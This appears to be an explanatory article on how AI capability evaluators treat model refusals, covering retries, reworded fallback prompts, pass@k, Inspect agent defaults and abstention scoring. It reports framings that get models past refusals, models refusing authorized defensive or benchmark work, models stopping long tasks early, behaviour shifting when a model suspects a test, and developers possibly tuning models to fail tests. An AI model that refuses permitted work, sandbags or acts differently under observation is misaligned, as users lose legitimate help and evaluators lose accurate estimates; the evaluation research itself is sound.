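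For GDP.pdf, which tests reasoning over long professional documents, Artificial Analysis makes five attempts at each of 100 tasks. Errors and missing attempts score zero and still count toward the denominator of 500. On AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, abstentions neither gain nor lose points in the net score.

Harvey LAB-AA, a benchmark of legal work, gives a model zero on every measure of quality if it abandons a task or submits an empty document. A refusal would probably be treated the same way. But Artificial Analysis leaves these tasks out when it calculates the average number of hallucinations (false or unsupported statements) per task. An empty document contains no false statements, so including it would lower the average and make the model look more accurate.

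## Why do evaluators ask again, and what do repeated attempts add?

Scoring a refused item as zero, or dropping it, leaves open how the model would have done. Sending the item again sometimes settles this, because the model may attempt it the second time. The case for asking again is strongest in tests for dangerous capabilities. It has three steps:

1. A test for dangerous capabilities should estimate what a determined user could get from the model.
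2. A determined user can get past some refusals, either by asking again or by training the model to stop refusing.
3. A score that treats those refusals as failures is therefore too low.

### What a determined user could get

In its guidelines on elicitation, METR (2024), a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, recommends measuring what a model could do after a plausible amount of further work. It gives three reasons. First, someone might steal the model or modify it. Second, even if nobody can, users of a popular model will try many prompts and tools, and what they will find is hard to predict. Third, a developer could adjust a model to fail the particular tasks in a test while keeping most of the underlying ability.

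How much effort evaluators should assume a user will make depends on the user. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* points out that malicious actors differ in technical skill, subject knowledge and computing resources. Sending the same request twice takes almost none of these, so evaluators can reasonably assume that even an unskilled attacker would do it.

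There is good evidence that some refusals are a matter of chance. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models, 20 times each, and had another model label every response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received more than one label. Part of this variation came from changing the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words. With the temperature fixed at 1.0, 12% to 24% of requests still received more than one label over five attempts.

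Responses to borderline requests varied most. Of 112 requests related to copyright, 89% were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 responses had the same label. None of the 15 requests about self-harm were unstable. This probably matters for benchmarks, because many refused items are legitimate questions that resemble dangerous ones.

These figures overstate what a retry would achieve, because they also count changes from refusal to partial compliance and changes caused by occasional mistakes by the labelling model. Most requests received the same label all 20 times. Raising the temperature didn't make the models more compliant overall. Full compliance was lowest, at 3.0%, at the highest temperature, perhaps because the responses became less coherent.

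Other refusals occur on every attempt, but someone with access to the model's weights could still remove them. METR lists "ethical refusals" among "spurious" failures, which can change a score a lot without reflecting the model's underlying capability. It expects small amounts of fine-tuning (further training on examples) to remove them. Repeating the same prompt can't show how the model would respond after that fine-tuning.

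A refused item lowers the estimate only if the model could have answered it correctly. METR accepts that evaluators will overestimate a model if they excuse real failures, and underestimate it if they miss failures that were easy to fix. When evaluators retry refused items, any extra points come from the tested model's correct answers, so they don't have to assume which items it could have answered.

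### When refusals belong in the score

The main objection to retrying applies to tests of the performance users actually get. A user who gets a refusal benefits little if the model would have answered on the fourth attempt, so evaluators should retry in these tests only if the product does so automatically or its users normally would.

 

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) advises evaluators to decide first whether they want to make a test more accurate, predict real-world performance or find safety-critical actions. When models refuse, these goals lead to two scores. The score from first responses measures how the product performs, and the score after retries measures what a persistent user could get from it. Evaluators can calculate both from one set of runs if the harness records every response.

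### What current guidance asks for

The most explicit official text is the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI). The Commission released the code on 10 July 2025 to help developers comply with the EU's AI Act. The code is voluntary, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

Appendix 3.2 of the code commits developers who sign the code to using techniques that "minimise the risk of under-elicitation". Their elicitation must be at least as capable as that of the people likely to misuse the model, and must also "match the expected use context". Appendix 3.3 separately requires tests of how well safeguards work, including under attack.

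Appendix 3.4 of the code requires developers to give their evaluation teams enough engineering support to find and fix "model refusals which might lead to artificially lowered capability estimates", and enough computing power to run tests again. The code doesn't set a number of retries.

METR's guidelines let an evaluator respond to a refusal by fixing the cause and rerunning the task, correcting the failure and continuing from that point, or counting the run as a success. Counting every refused run as a success gives the upper bound from the previous section, which was 92% for model A. METR also says that evaluators shouldn't use their discretion over reruns to reduce the total score, and treats a significantly lower score after reruns as evidence of gaming. This rule makes sense for a safety test, where the worry is a score that is too low, but it would bias a comparison if evaluators reran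 one model more generously than another. METR had not run a full evaluation this way when it published the guidelines, and called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only".

The July 2026 guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science says there is no robust way to avoid unintended refusals and recommends checking the logs for them. It also recommends that evaluators develop their prompts and settings on different items from those used for the final score, whereas METR allows them to fix spurious failures on the final test itself. This difference matters little for unchanged retries if the evaluator sets their number in advance, but it matters more for reworded requests, because an evaluator could keep rewording a request until the model answers that item correctly.

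Guidance for developers' own safety policies tends to be more general. A METR (2025) template, updated in November 2025, calls for "state-of-the-art elicitation techniques to avoid underestimating model capabilities". According to an earlier version (METR, 2025), the template describes a hypothetical developer and draws mainly on the EU code. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers' actual practices with Appendix 3.2. One such practice is giving a model five attempts at some tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and counting the best one, which differs from retrying after a refusal.

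### How much an unchanged retry can add

Suppose that a model refuses each request with probability r, regardless of what happened on earlier attempts, and that a is its accuracy when it answers. The evaluator allows up to N retries and stops as soon as the model answers. An item goes unanswered only if the model refuses all N + 1 requests, which has probability r^(N+1). The expected score is therefore

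a(1 − r^(N+1)).

With r = 0.3 and a = 0.8, the score is 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% without retries and 0.8 × (1 − 0.09) = 72.8% with one retry. More retries can't raise it above 80%, the model's accuracy when it answers.

If the model always refuses the same 30% of items, retries add nothing. Many real cases probably fall in between. The last column of the table assumes the model always refuses 20% of the items and refuses the others 12.5% of the time, which again gives an average refusal rate of 30%.

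| Retries allowed | Every refusal is independent | The same 30% of items are always refused | A mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56% | 56% | 56% |
| 1 | 72.8% | 56% | 63.0% |
| 2 | 77.8% | 56% | 63.9% |
| 3 | 79.4% | 56% | 64.0% |

In the mixture, the first retry recovers most of the items that retries can recover, and the model never answers nearly all of the rest. Evaluators can see this pattern in the logs. On a 100-item test with 30 initial refusals, the first retry would clear about 21 of them if refusals were independent. In the mixture, it would clear about 9, and the second retry about one more. An evaluator who sees the number of cleared refusals drop this quickly has little reason to keep retrying.

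The calculation also assumes that the model is as accurate on the items it first refused as on those it answered immediately. If only 40% of its answers to the refused items were correct, one retry would raise the score in the independent case to 64.4% instead of 72.8%.

The cause of the refusal affects how well retries work. A retry sends an input classifier the same text, so the result will probably be the same unless the request was close to the classifier's threshold. *ReAct Agent*, a page of the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect documentation, says retrying may help with such borderline requests. An output classifier is more likely to reach a different result, because the model may write something different the second time. Anthropic warns that a refused request will usually be refused again, which suggests that the independent column is too optimistic, at least for Claude.

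Evaluators could make responses more varied by raising the temperature. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) sampled ten responses to each prompt that a model had refused when always choosing the most likely next word. With ordinary sampling, the share of prompts that received at least one coherent answer grew with the temperature. But a higher temperature can change answer quality, so an evaluator who raises it only for retries is no longer repeating the same test.

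### Retries and the best of several answers

A retry after a refusal gives the model another chance to answer, but the first answer is final. Many evaluations instead collect several answers and count the item as correct if any of them is right, a measure called pass@k, where k is the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Pass@k, which counts a question as correct if any of k attempts is correct, rewards luck as well as ability. A model that never refuses and guesses at random on four-option multiple-choice questions scores 25% on average. Allowing three retries after refusals doesn't change that score, but with pass@4 the expected score rises to 1 − 0.75^4 = 68.4%.

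The same thing can happen to the model that refuses 30% of requests. It has a 56% chance of answering correctly on any one attempt. If its attempts are independent, its pass@4 is 96.3%, compared with 79.4% when evaluators retry only refusals, up to three times. Both methods allow at most four requests per item, but pass@4 also gives the model new chances after wrong answers.

Counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeds is appropriate when the user could tell which answer was right. For example, someone who asks for a computer program can run each version and keep the one that works. Someone who receives four conflicting answers to a chemistry question and can't check them has gained much less than pass@4 suggests. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* recommends allowing many attempts where the threat justifies it, and gives coding as an example. The paper treats correcting spurious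 failures as a separate step.

Pass@k also makes refusals harder to see. If a model refuses each attempt independently with a probability of 30%, the chance that it refuses all five attempts at an item is only 0.2%. Refusals may therefore barely affect its pass@5 score, even though a user who asks once has a 30% chance of being refused.

### One refusal in a long task

An agent may send a model hundreds of requests while working on one item, and a single refusal can end the run. If the chance of a refusal at each request is q, the chance of completing n requests without one is (1 − q)^n. With q = 1%, an agent gets through 50 requests without a refusal 61% of the time, 100 requests 37% of the time, and 200 requests 13% of the time. An agent that would otherwise solve 80% of tasks that take 100 requests would score 29%.

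If refusals are independent, allowing one retry per step reduces the chance that a refusal ends the run at that step from 1% to 0.01%, and the score recovers to 79%. But an agent's requests usually include the earlier conversation, so a file or search result that triggered a classifier may still be there on the next attempt. If a fifth of the refusals persisted through every retry, those refusals would end about 18% of 100-step runs.

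Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, concluded that refusals had probably lowered their agents' scores on the 40 cybersecurity challenges in Cybench. They ran each challenge ten times, with up to 2.5 million tokens (units of text) per attempt and no limit on the number of actions. The scores were unexpectedly low, and in some of the low-scoring transcripts they found agents that declined key steps, often as "too dangerous", or stopped halfway through. Their keyword search was too unreliable to measure how much refusals affected the results.

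### Inspect's default settings

Evaluators may not realise that their software has a default retry policy. By default, Inspect's general-purpose agent, `react()`, does not retry after a refusal. If a classifier blocks one request, the agent stops and the unfinished item goes to scoring. Inspect's agent for longer tasks, `deepagent()`, retries up to three times, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Deep Agent*.

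The limit applies to each step, so `deepagent()` can make three retries at one step and three more at a later one. The setting also covers its subagents, which handle parts of the task. If a subagent runs out of retries, the main agent receives the refusal text and can try another approach. A block that would end a `react()` run may therefore only delay a `deepagent()` run.

The institute has observed no difference in performance between the two agents on shorter but still difficult benchmarks such as Cybench. The defaults are more likely to matter for a model with strict classifiers, especially on long tasks. An evaluator who switched agents could then mistake the effect of the retries for the benefit of better planning.

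The retry setting, `retry_refusals`, responds only to the stop reason "content_filter", so it may miss refusals that the model writes itself. But when a model stops using its tools, `react()` by default sends a message asking it to proceed using its best judgement, or to submit its answer if it has finished. A model that has just written "I can't help with this" could receive that message too, and the evaluator would then have asked again in different words without having decided to.

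A third setting, `attempts`, lets a model submit again after a wrong answer and defaults to one. Raising it makes the test more like one that scores the best of several answers, so evaluators who only want to deal with refusals should keep the default.

The software version can also matter. The UK AI Security Institute's *Changelog* (2026) lists eleven releases of Inspect in October 2026. The 15 October release included fixes to make Grok and Meta's Muse models report refusals when evaluators reach them through a LiteLLM proxy, a connecting service. Before that, `retry_refusals` may have had no effect on some refusals from those models, even when evaluators had turned it on.

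## What changes when the refused request is reworded?

A model may refuse some items no matter how often the evaluator repeats them, but rewording the request in a fallback prompt sometimes gets an answer. The new wording can also make the question easier or harder, or turn it into a different question. Before adding the answer to the score, the evaluator needs to know whether the original answer key still applies and whether a correct answer still takes the same skill.

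### Five kinds of fallback prompt

The examples below reword the influenza question, whose answer is sialic acid.

| What changes | Example | Answer key | Skill required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose or authorization | "I'm revising for a first-year biology exam. Which molecule on airway cells does influenza attach to?" | Same | Same, unless the added context gives a hint |
| Role or persona | "You are a biology tutor. Which molecule on airway cells does influenza attach to?" | Same for a short fact, but may not fit a longer answer | Usually the same |
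| Output format | "Does influenza attach to sialic acid, insulin, collagen or keratin?" | Same | Recognising the answer instead of recalling it |
| Level of detail | "In general terms, how does influenza attach to airway cells?" | Needs changing, because "to a sugar on the surface" is now a fair answer | Less precise knowledge |
| The task itself | "Is a textbook right to say that influenza attaches to sialic acid?" | New key: "yes" | Judging a statement |

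Adding a new purpose or role can alter the answer as well as the refusal rate, even though it seems the safest change because the question itself stays the same. *DeflectBench* (Kanke, 2026) asked four models for bad arguments against 80 claims, such as "Argentina won the 2022 FIFA World Cup". One kind of bad argument changes the subject to someone else's faults ("What about France's 2018 win?"). With a plain request, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 37.6% of the time and GPT-5.5 32.8%. When the prompt gave the model the role of a debate coach preparing examples for students, neither refused more than 0.6% of the time.

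However, depending on the model, 89% to 99% of responses to the coach prompt named the fallacy next to the argument. This is useful in a lesson, but an evaluator measuring how persuasive the arguments were would be grading labelled teaching examples. Kanke also cautions that the wordings differed in role, format and stated intent at once, so the experiment can't show which change mattered.

The effect of a role also depends on the model. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) varied the standing instructions for a set of biology prompts. Refusal rates changed by at most 6.7 points for Anthropic's models and by 26.7 to 86.7 points for the others.

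Changing the task has the clearest effect on what the score means. *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests* (2026) compares pairs of requests that differ in one feature, and reports especially large changes in behaviour when a request for help becomes a question about whether an action is acceptable. A model that explains why a researcher shouldn't delete inconvenient data has shown some knowledge of research ethics, but not the ability to analyse the data.

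In the same paper, the language model used to write the fallback prompts refused 40 of the 200 requests it received. An evaluator could lose items this way before the tested model sees them, and the lost items would probably be among the most sensitive.

### When reassurance backfires

Some evidence suggests that explaining why a question is legitimate can make a model more likely to refuse it. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI data company Scale AI, examined 2,390 conversations from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. It covered three models from 2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. The models refused 12.2% of the prompts, even though all of them were for authorized defensive work.

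Prompts that mentioned authorization, such as by saying the student was on the "blue team" (the defenders), were refused 21.8% of the time, compared with 11.6% for the rest. This difference alone doesn't show that the wording caused the refusals, because students may have mentioned authorization mainly when asking for something sensitive.

Campbell and colleagues had a language model remove the authorization language from the requests while keeping the technical content and security terms. The refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%.

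It isn't entirely clear how they made this comparison. The paper describes it as rephrasing refused prompts, but 21.8% is the rate for all prompts with authorization language. Refused prompts alone would have started at 100%. There are two possibilities:

- **They reworded every prompt with authorization language.** The new wording could then cause refusals as well as remove them, and the fall of 8 points is a fair estimate of the net effect.
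- **They reworded only the refused prompts and assumed that the models would still answer the others.** The rate could then only go down. Some of the fall might then be chance, because unchanged retries clear some refusals too.

An unchanged rerun of the same prompts would have shown how much of the drop in refusals was due to chance, but the paper doesn't report one. The published rates also imply that only about 6% of the conversations, or roughly 135, contained authorization language, so refusals fell from about 29 to about 18.

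The method for detecting refusals, which searched for stock phrases, adds more uncertainty. Three of the researchers labelled 200 responses by hand, and the method matched their majority label 80% of the time. It classed 50% of those responses as refusals, whereas the researchers classed 35% that way. One of its phrases was "potentially malicious", which could easily appear in a helpful answer about a suspicious file. Rewording the prompts may therefore have reduced warnings as well as refusals.

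The size of the effect is uncertain, but other studies also suggest that explaining a request can increase refusals. In Kanke's experiment, adding "I'm running a political campaign" raised GPT-5.5's refusal rate from 32.8% to 100%. In *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests*, stating the requester's motive raised the refusal rate from 55% to 63% across eight models. Refusing was more reasonable in these cases because the stated purposes were less innocent than defending a network.

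Campbell and colleagues suggest that even an honest justification might fail, either because it signals that the request is sensitive or because it resembles the false claims people make to get around a model's safeguards. An evaluator planning to add a justification should probably also try removing any justification already in the prompt.

### When a model's reasoning mentions a test

An evaluator could also tell the model that the request is part of a capability test. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (Zhuang and Aranguri, 2026) provides related evidence about "capabilities framing", which in that paper means what the model writes in its reasoning before it answers, not the wording of the prompt.

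The open model Qwen3-32B received 55 harmful requests from a safety benchmark called FORTRESS and produced 500 responses to each request in each condition. In some responses, the model's reasoning included a remark that the user might be testing it. A second language model sorted these remarks by the test's supposed purpose. Capabilities remarks were about what the model could do, such as following complex instructions, and safety remarks were about what it would refuse to do.

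The researchers also steered the model's internal activity to make remarks about tests more or less likely. The model complied more often after capabilities remarks in all three conditions:

| Condition | Complied after a capabilities remark | Complied after a safety remark | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 57.3% | 25.2% | 32.1 points |
| Steered towards remarks about tests | 71.3% | 25.8% | 45.5 points |
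| Steered away from remarks about tests | 59.6% | 36.1% | 23.6 points |

Zhuang and Aranguri warn against treating the differences between conditions as causal. The comparison includes only responses that mentioned a test, and steering changes which responses those are. Steering may have changed the kind of remark the model made, or removed more of one kind than the other. Zhuang and Aranguri also chose the 55 requests most likely to produce remarks about tests, so the figures may not apply to ordinary requests.

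To get better evidence about causes, the researchers took reasoning that didn't mention a test, replaced one sentence with a remark about testing, and let the model continue 50 times for each of 52 requests. The model refused 48.8% of the time when the remark was about testing its ability to follow complex instructions, 70.7% when it was about testing its ability to refuse, and 58.7% when it was a neutral remark that the user might be testing it. Part of the paper's text reverses the direction of these effects, but its table of refusal rates and its conclusion agree with the figures here. The general pattern also appeared in a second open model, OLMo-3-32B-Think.

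This doesn't mean evaluators should announce a capability test, because every inserted remark, including those about capabilities, led to more refusals than leaving the reasoning alone. The experiment also measured compliance with harmful requests, not the accuracy of answers. And it changed the model's reasoning, which evaluators of commercial models usually can't do.

*The Prompt Is the Tell, Not the Reasoning Trace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives more direct evidence on prompts. A notice that safety researchers would review the response made one model 34 percentage points less likely to refuse harmful requests and another 22 points more likely. Evaluators who add the same notice for every model may therefore help some models and hinder others.

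### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

A well-known argument about reasoning models and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle shows what can happen when a fallback prompt changes the task. The puzzle has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves, or 31 for 5 disks and 255 for 8.

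*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) tested whether models could write out every move of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. A simulator checked 25 responses from each model at each puzzle size. Reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy began to collapse at 7 or 8 disks and then fell to nearly zero. The paper concluded that these models had a basic limit on their reasoning.

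Critics argued that some of the models had declined to finish a long task, and that the simulator recorded this as a failure to solve the puzzle. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) quotes a model that described the pattern and then stopped "to avoid making this too long". *The refusal problem in large language models* (Goedecke) describes similar behaviour in GPT-4o. When asked to count the letters in the French name of every number up to 1,000, it would do ten or twenty and then object to the length, but it would carry on if the user kept telling it to continue.

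Lawsen then asked four models to write a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, instead of listing the moves themselves. He reports "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens, but says he couldn't afford enough trials for firm statistics. At his estimate of 10 tokens per move, writing out all 32,767 moves would have taken about 330,000 tokens, more than the 64,000 that Shojaee and colleagues had allowed.

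The token limit can't explain the failures at 8 disks, though, because 64,000 tokens are enough for about 12 disks by Lawsen's corrected arithmetic. He infers that the models chose to stop early.

The position of the first mistake helps test that explanation. A model that stops because of length should leave a correct but incomplete list, whereas one that loses its place should make a wrong move. In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues report that the first wrong move with 8 disks typically came around move 40 of 255. They had also filtered out responses that didn't follow the requested format, which may have removed some explicit refusals to write the list. Early stopping was therefore probably not the main cause of the failures they counted at that size.

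A replication by Su, Marques and colleagues (2025), *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, supports the same conclusion. It tested puzzles of up to 8 disks, and accuracy still collapsed even though none of the outputs were cut off. When models instead made one move at a time, with a tool that showed the new position after each move, they did worse and often went in loops.

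However, a wrong move doesn't show that a model can't work out the solution. Rare mistakes add up over many moves, just as rare refusals do over a long agent task, so a model that gets each move right 99% of the time will complete a 255-move puzzle only about 8% of the time. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) supports this explanation. In its experiment, models received the method for choosing each move and had to give only the first part of a 10-disk solution. Accuracy still fell as the number of moves grew, in a pattern consistent with small errors adding up.

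The different versions of the task measure different things:

| Version | What the model produces | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shojaee and colleagues | Every move, in one response | Collapse from 7 or 8 disks | Carrying out a long procedure without a mistake |
| Lawsen | A program that prints the moves | High accuracy with 15 disks, in few trials | Knowing the method and writing it as code |
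| Su and colleagues | One move at a time, using a tool | Collapse at smaller sizes than with the full list | Choosing the next move repeatedly from the current position |
| *A model of errors in transformers* | The first part of the list, with the method supplied | Accuracy falls as the list gets longer | Following a known method accurately |

Shojaee and colleagues object to using programs because standard solutions to these puzzles are probably in the models' training data. The objection is reasonable if the aim is to test step-by-step reasoning, but a program is enough for someone who only needs the puzzle solved. Either way, an evaluator shouldn't count a correct program as a correct list of moves.

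A better fallback prompt for a model that refuses because of the list's length would ask for the moves in blocks of 20. The answer key would stay the same, and the model would still have to produce every move itself.

The original study also included river-crossing puzzles that have no solution, as Lawsen and *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) both point out. A model that correctly said so would have scored zero, and rewording the request couldn't have fixed that. Shojaee and colleagues later limited their analysis to smaller versions of the puzzle.

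### Separating recovered refusals from the effect of wording

Answers to a fallback prompt can be hard to interpret even when the task stays the same. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) gave the model 1,122 lists of symptoms and asked for the ten most likely rare diseases for each. The prompt described the model as a clinical decision support system assisting a specialist. Fable 5 refused 1,115 of the cases, so the researchers sent those again with a plainer prompt that didn't mention this role.

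Fable 5 answered 104 of them (9.3%), and its first diagnosis was correct in 39.4% of those. The other models in the study got 20.9% to 27.7% right on the full set with the original prompt. Okonkwo and colleagues warn that the 104 cases are a self-selected group, so the comparison doesn't show that Fable 5 is better at diagnosis.

A breakdown by source shows how unrepresentative the group was. Fable 5 answered 42 of the 82 refused cases from one collection but only 2 of the 624 from another, which consisted largely of inherited metabolic disorders in children. (The paper attributes this breakdown to the original prompt, but the refusals add up to 1,011, the total for the plainer one.)

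The plainer prompt also left out that the disease was rare, so the model had to consider common illnesses too, which may have made the task harder. The researchers didn't repeat the original prompt, so they couldn't measure how many of the 104 cases an unchanged retry would have recovered. It would probably have recovered few, since the original prompt had produced only seven responses in 1,122 attempts.

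A better design would have three steps:

1. Send every item with the original wording.
2. Send the refused items again without changing them.
3. Send every item with the fallback wording, including those the model has already answered.

Retrying the refused requests unchanged shows how many the model would have answered by chance on a second try. If it answers 10 of 100 refused items on the unchanged retry and 40 with the fallback prompt, the new wording accounts for about 30 of those 40.

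Sending the fallback prompt for the answered items shows how the wording affects accuracy. Suppose that a model gets 80% of its answered items right with the original wording, and 60% of the refused items right with the fallback wording. The refused items might be harder, or the fallback wording might be worse. If accuracy on the answered items falls to 72% with the fallback wording, the evaluator can divide the gap of 20 points into two parts:

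80 − 60 = (80 − 72) + (72 − 60) = 8 + 12.

The 8 points are due to wording, because the items are the same and only the prompt changed. The other 12 points come from comparing different items with the same wording, so they may be due to harder items.

If the new wording also lowers accuracy by 8 points on the refused items, the model would have got about 68% of them right with the original wording. The evaluator can partly check this assumption using items that the model refused at first but answered on the unchanged retry, since these have answers in both wordings.

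Now suppose that the test has 100 items, that the model first refused 30 of them, and that it answers everything with the fallback wording. The evaluator could report three scores:

| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording where answered, fallback wording elsewhere | 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 60% | 74% |
| The same, with 8 points added back for the refused items | 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 68% | 76.4% |
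| Fallback wording for every item | 0.7 × 72% + 0.3 × 60% | 68.4% |

The 76.4% score is the best estimate of how the model would have done with the original wording, but it depends on the assumption about the refused items. The 68.4% score is easier to defend for comparing models because every answer comes from the same prompt, but the other models must receive that prompt too.

The fallback prompt will probably leave some items unanswered, and it may cause the model to refuse items it answered before. The evaluator should measure the effect on accuracy using only items the model answered in both wordings, and report the new refusals separately. This measurement doesn't cover items the model refused in both wordings.

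A small test can't separate these effects well. With 70 answered items and 30 refused ones, the 12-point difference has a margin of error of about 20 points at 95% confidence. With ten times as many items, the margin is about 6.5 points.

Other models' results can provide a separate check on whether the refused questions were harder. On MedQA, a set of US medical licensing questions, Fable 5 refused 222 questions and got 36 wrong. Okonkwo and colleagues found that 215 of these 258 questions were answered correctly by all three other models. Even if those 215 include all 36 that Fable 5 got wrong, the other models all answered at least 179 (81%) of the refused questions correctly, so most of the refused questions can't have been especially hard.

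The results are easier to interpret if the two prompts differ as little as possible. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025), which tests abstention, uses pairs of prompts that share the same design and formatting and differ only in how strongly they encourage the model to decline and how many of their worked examples demonstrate declining. If an evaluator changes the role, format and level of detail together, the design above can measure the combined effect but can't show which change caused it.

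## What happens when a model is told it must answer?

A fallback prompt can leave the question unchanged and add an instruction such as "You must answer" or "Do not say that you don't know." Some evaluators put an instruction like this in the original prompt, because a test with no blanks is easier to score. The instruction most clearly affects abstentions. A model that would have replied "I don't know" gives its best guess instead, which is sometimes right.

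### What guessing adds to a score

Suppose a model takes a 100-question test. It can reliably answer 60 of the questions but can only guess on the other 40, with a 25% chance of getting each one right.

| | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model may abstain | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 |
| The model must answer | 70 | 30 | 0 | 40 |

The model's knowledge is the same in both cases. Its accuracy rises by 10 points through lucky guesses, but it also gives 30 wrong answers that a user might believe. The number of right answers minus the number of wrong answers falls from 60 to 40.

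An evaluator who knows the odds of a lucky guess can undo the effect on accuracy. If K is the share of questions the model knows and g is the chance that a guess is right, forced accuracy is A = K + g(1 − K), so

K = (A − g) / (1 − g) = (0.70 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 60%.

The correction assumes that each answer is either known or a blind guess. But if the model can rule out two of the four options on each of the 40 questions, it will get about 20 right and score 80%. The extra points then partly reflect real knowledge that the abstentions had hidden, which is the main argument for forcing an answer. Two models may have the same knowledge but different confidence thresholds for answering, and plain accuracy favours the one with the lower threshold.

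Open questions have no options to choose from, so g is close to zero. The instruction then adds few right answers and nearly 40 wrong ones.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that ordinary scoring encourages guessing even when a model isn't told it must answer. Most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a guess can raise the score but never lower it. Developers who optimise their models for these benchmarks may therefore be teaching them to guess. When the researchers asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to respond only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates.

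### Scores that give abstention its own value

Kalai and colleagues propose changing the scoring of existing benchmarks and stating the new rule in the prompt. The evaluator picks a confidence threshold, t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If p is the chance that the model's answer is right, answering has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

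which is above zero only when p is greater than t. A model that wants the highest score should therefore answer when it is more than t confident and abstain otherwise. The table applies the rule to the 100 questions.

| Threshold | Cost of a wrong answer | Score if the model abstains on 40 | Score if it must answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.25 | 60 | 62.5 |
| 25% | 0.33 | 60 | 60 |
| 50% | 1 | 60 | 40 |
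| 75% | 3 | 60 | −20 |
| 90% | 9 | 60 | −200 |

The paper lists the penalty for a wrong answer at a 75% threshold as 2, but its formula gives 3. Guessing raises the expected score only when the threshold is below 25%, the chance that a guess is right. The best threshold depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, so it should be higher for a test of drug doses than for a pub quiz.

Models may not follow the rule. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on short factual questions. The prompt used a variant of the rule that ranks models in the same order but gives t points for an abstention and none for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 75%, the model that abstains on 40 questions would get 60 + 40 × 0.75 = 90 points, and the model that must answer would get 70.

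With a 75% threshold, Moon's 12 models abstained on an average of 20% of questions, and all 12 scored worse than a model that abstained on every question would have. When Moon added a line limiting the reply to an answer or "I abstain", the average abstention rate rose to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point.

Larger models seem to do better, though imperfectly. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Gemma 27B abstained more often as the stated threshold rose, but it gave too little weight to its own confidence, with an extra point of confidence offsetting only about 0.66 points of threshold. Moon also cites a test of four frontier models that abstained more at higher thresholds, but at thresholds of 75% and 90% they still scored lower than they would have by always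 abstaining.

A high abstention rate is therefore weak evidence that a model abstains on the questions it would otherwise get wrong. The rate may be high only because the prompt offered "I abstain" as a reply.

### The AA-Omniscience measures

Artificial Analysis uses a simpler approach for its factual test, AA-Omniscience. The current version, 1.1, has 3,000 questions on 42 topics. The Net Score adds points for correct answers, subtracts points for wrong ones, and does neither for abstentions. If a wrong answer subtracts as many points as a correct one adds, the Net Score is the "right minus wrong" column in the first table, and forcing the model to answer lowers it from 60 to 40.

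The company's overall Intelligence Index doesn't use the Net Score. It uses two separate measures:

- **Accuracy**, the share of correct answers, makes up 10% of the index.
- **The non-hallucination rate**, which is 1 minus the hallucination rate, makes up 5%.

The methodology page doesn't specify the denominator of the hallucination rate. In the example, forcing the model to answer would raise the rate from 0% to 30% if the denominator is all questions, and from 0% to 100% if it is only the questions the model didn't get right. The 10 extra points of accuracy would add 1 point to the index, while the higher hallucination rate would subtract 1.5 points in the first case and 5 in the second. The index would fall in both cases, even though accuracy has twice the weight of the hallucination rate.

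### Does the model abstain on the right questions?

A net score mixes how much a model knows with how well it chooses when to abstain. The Refusal Index, from *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, is meant to measure only the second. The paper calls abstentions "refusals". For each question i, let r_i be the chance that the model abstains and w_i the chance that its answer would be wrong. Then

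Refusal Index = correlation between the rank of r_i and the rank of w_i.

The index is 1 when the model is most likely to abstain on the questions it is most likely to get wrong, and 0 when its abstentions are unrelated to its errors.

A normal test doesn't reveal these chances, so the researchers estimate the index by running the test twice:

1. The model takes the whole test and may return "UNANSWERED".
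2. It receives the unanswered questions again, with an instruction always to give an answer. Any question it still doesn't answer counts as wrong.
3. The researchers count how many questions fall into each of four groups: answered and right, answered and wrong, abstained but right when forced, and abstained and wrong when forced.
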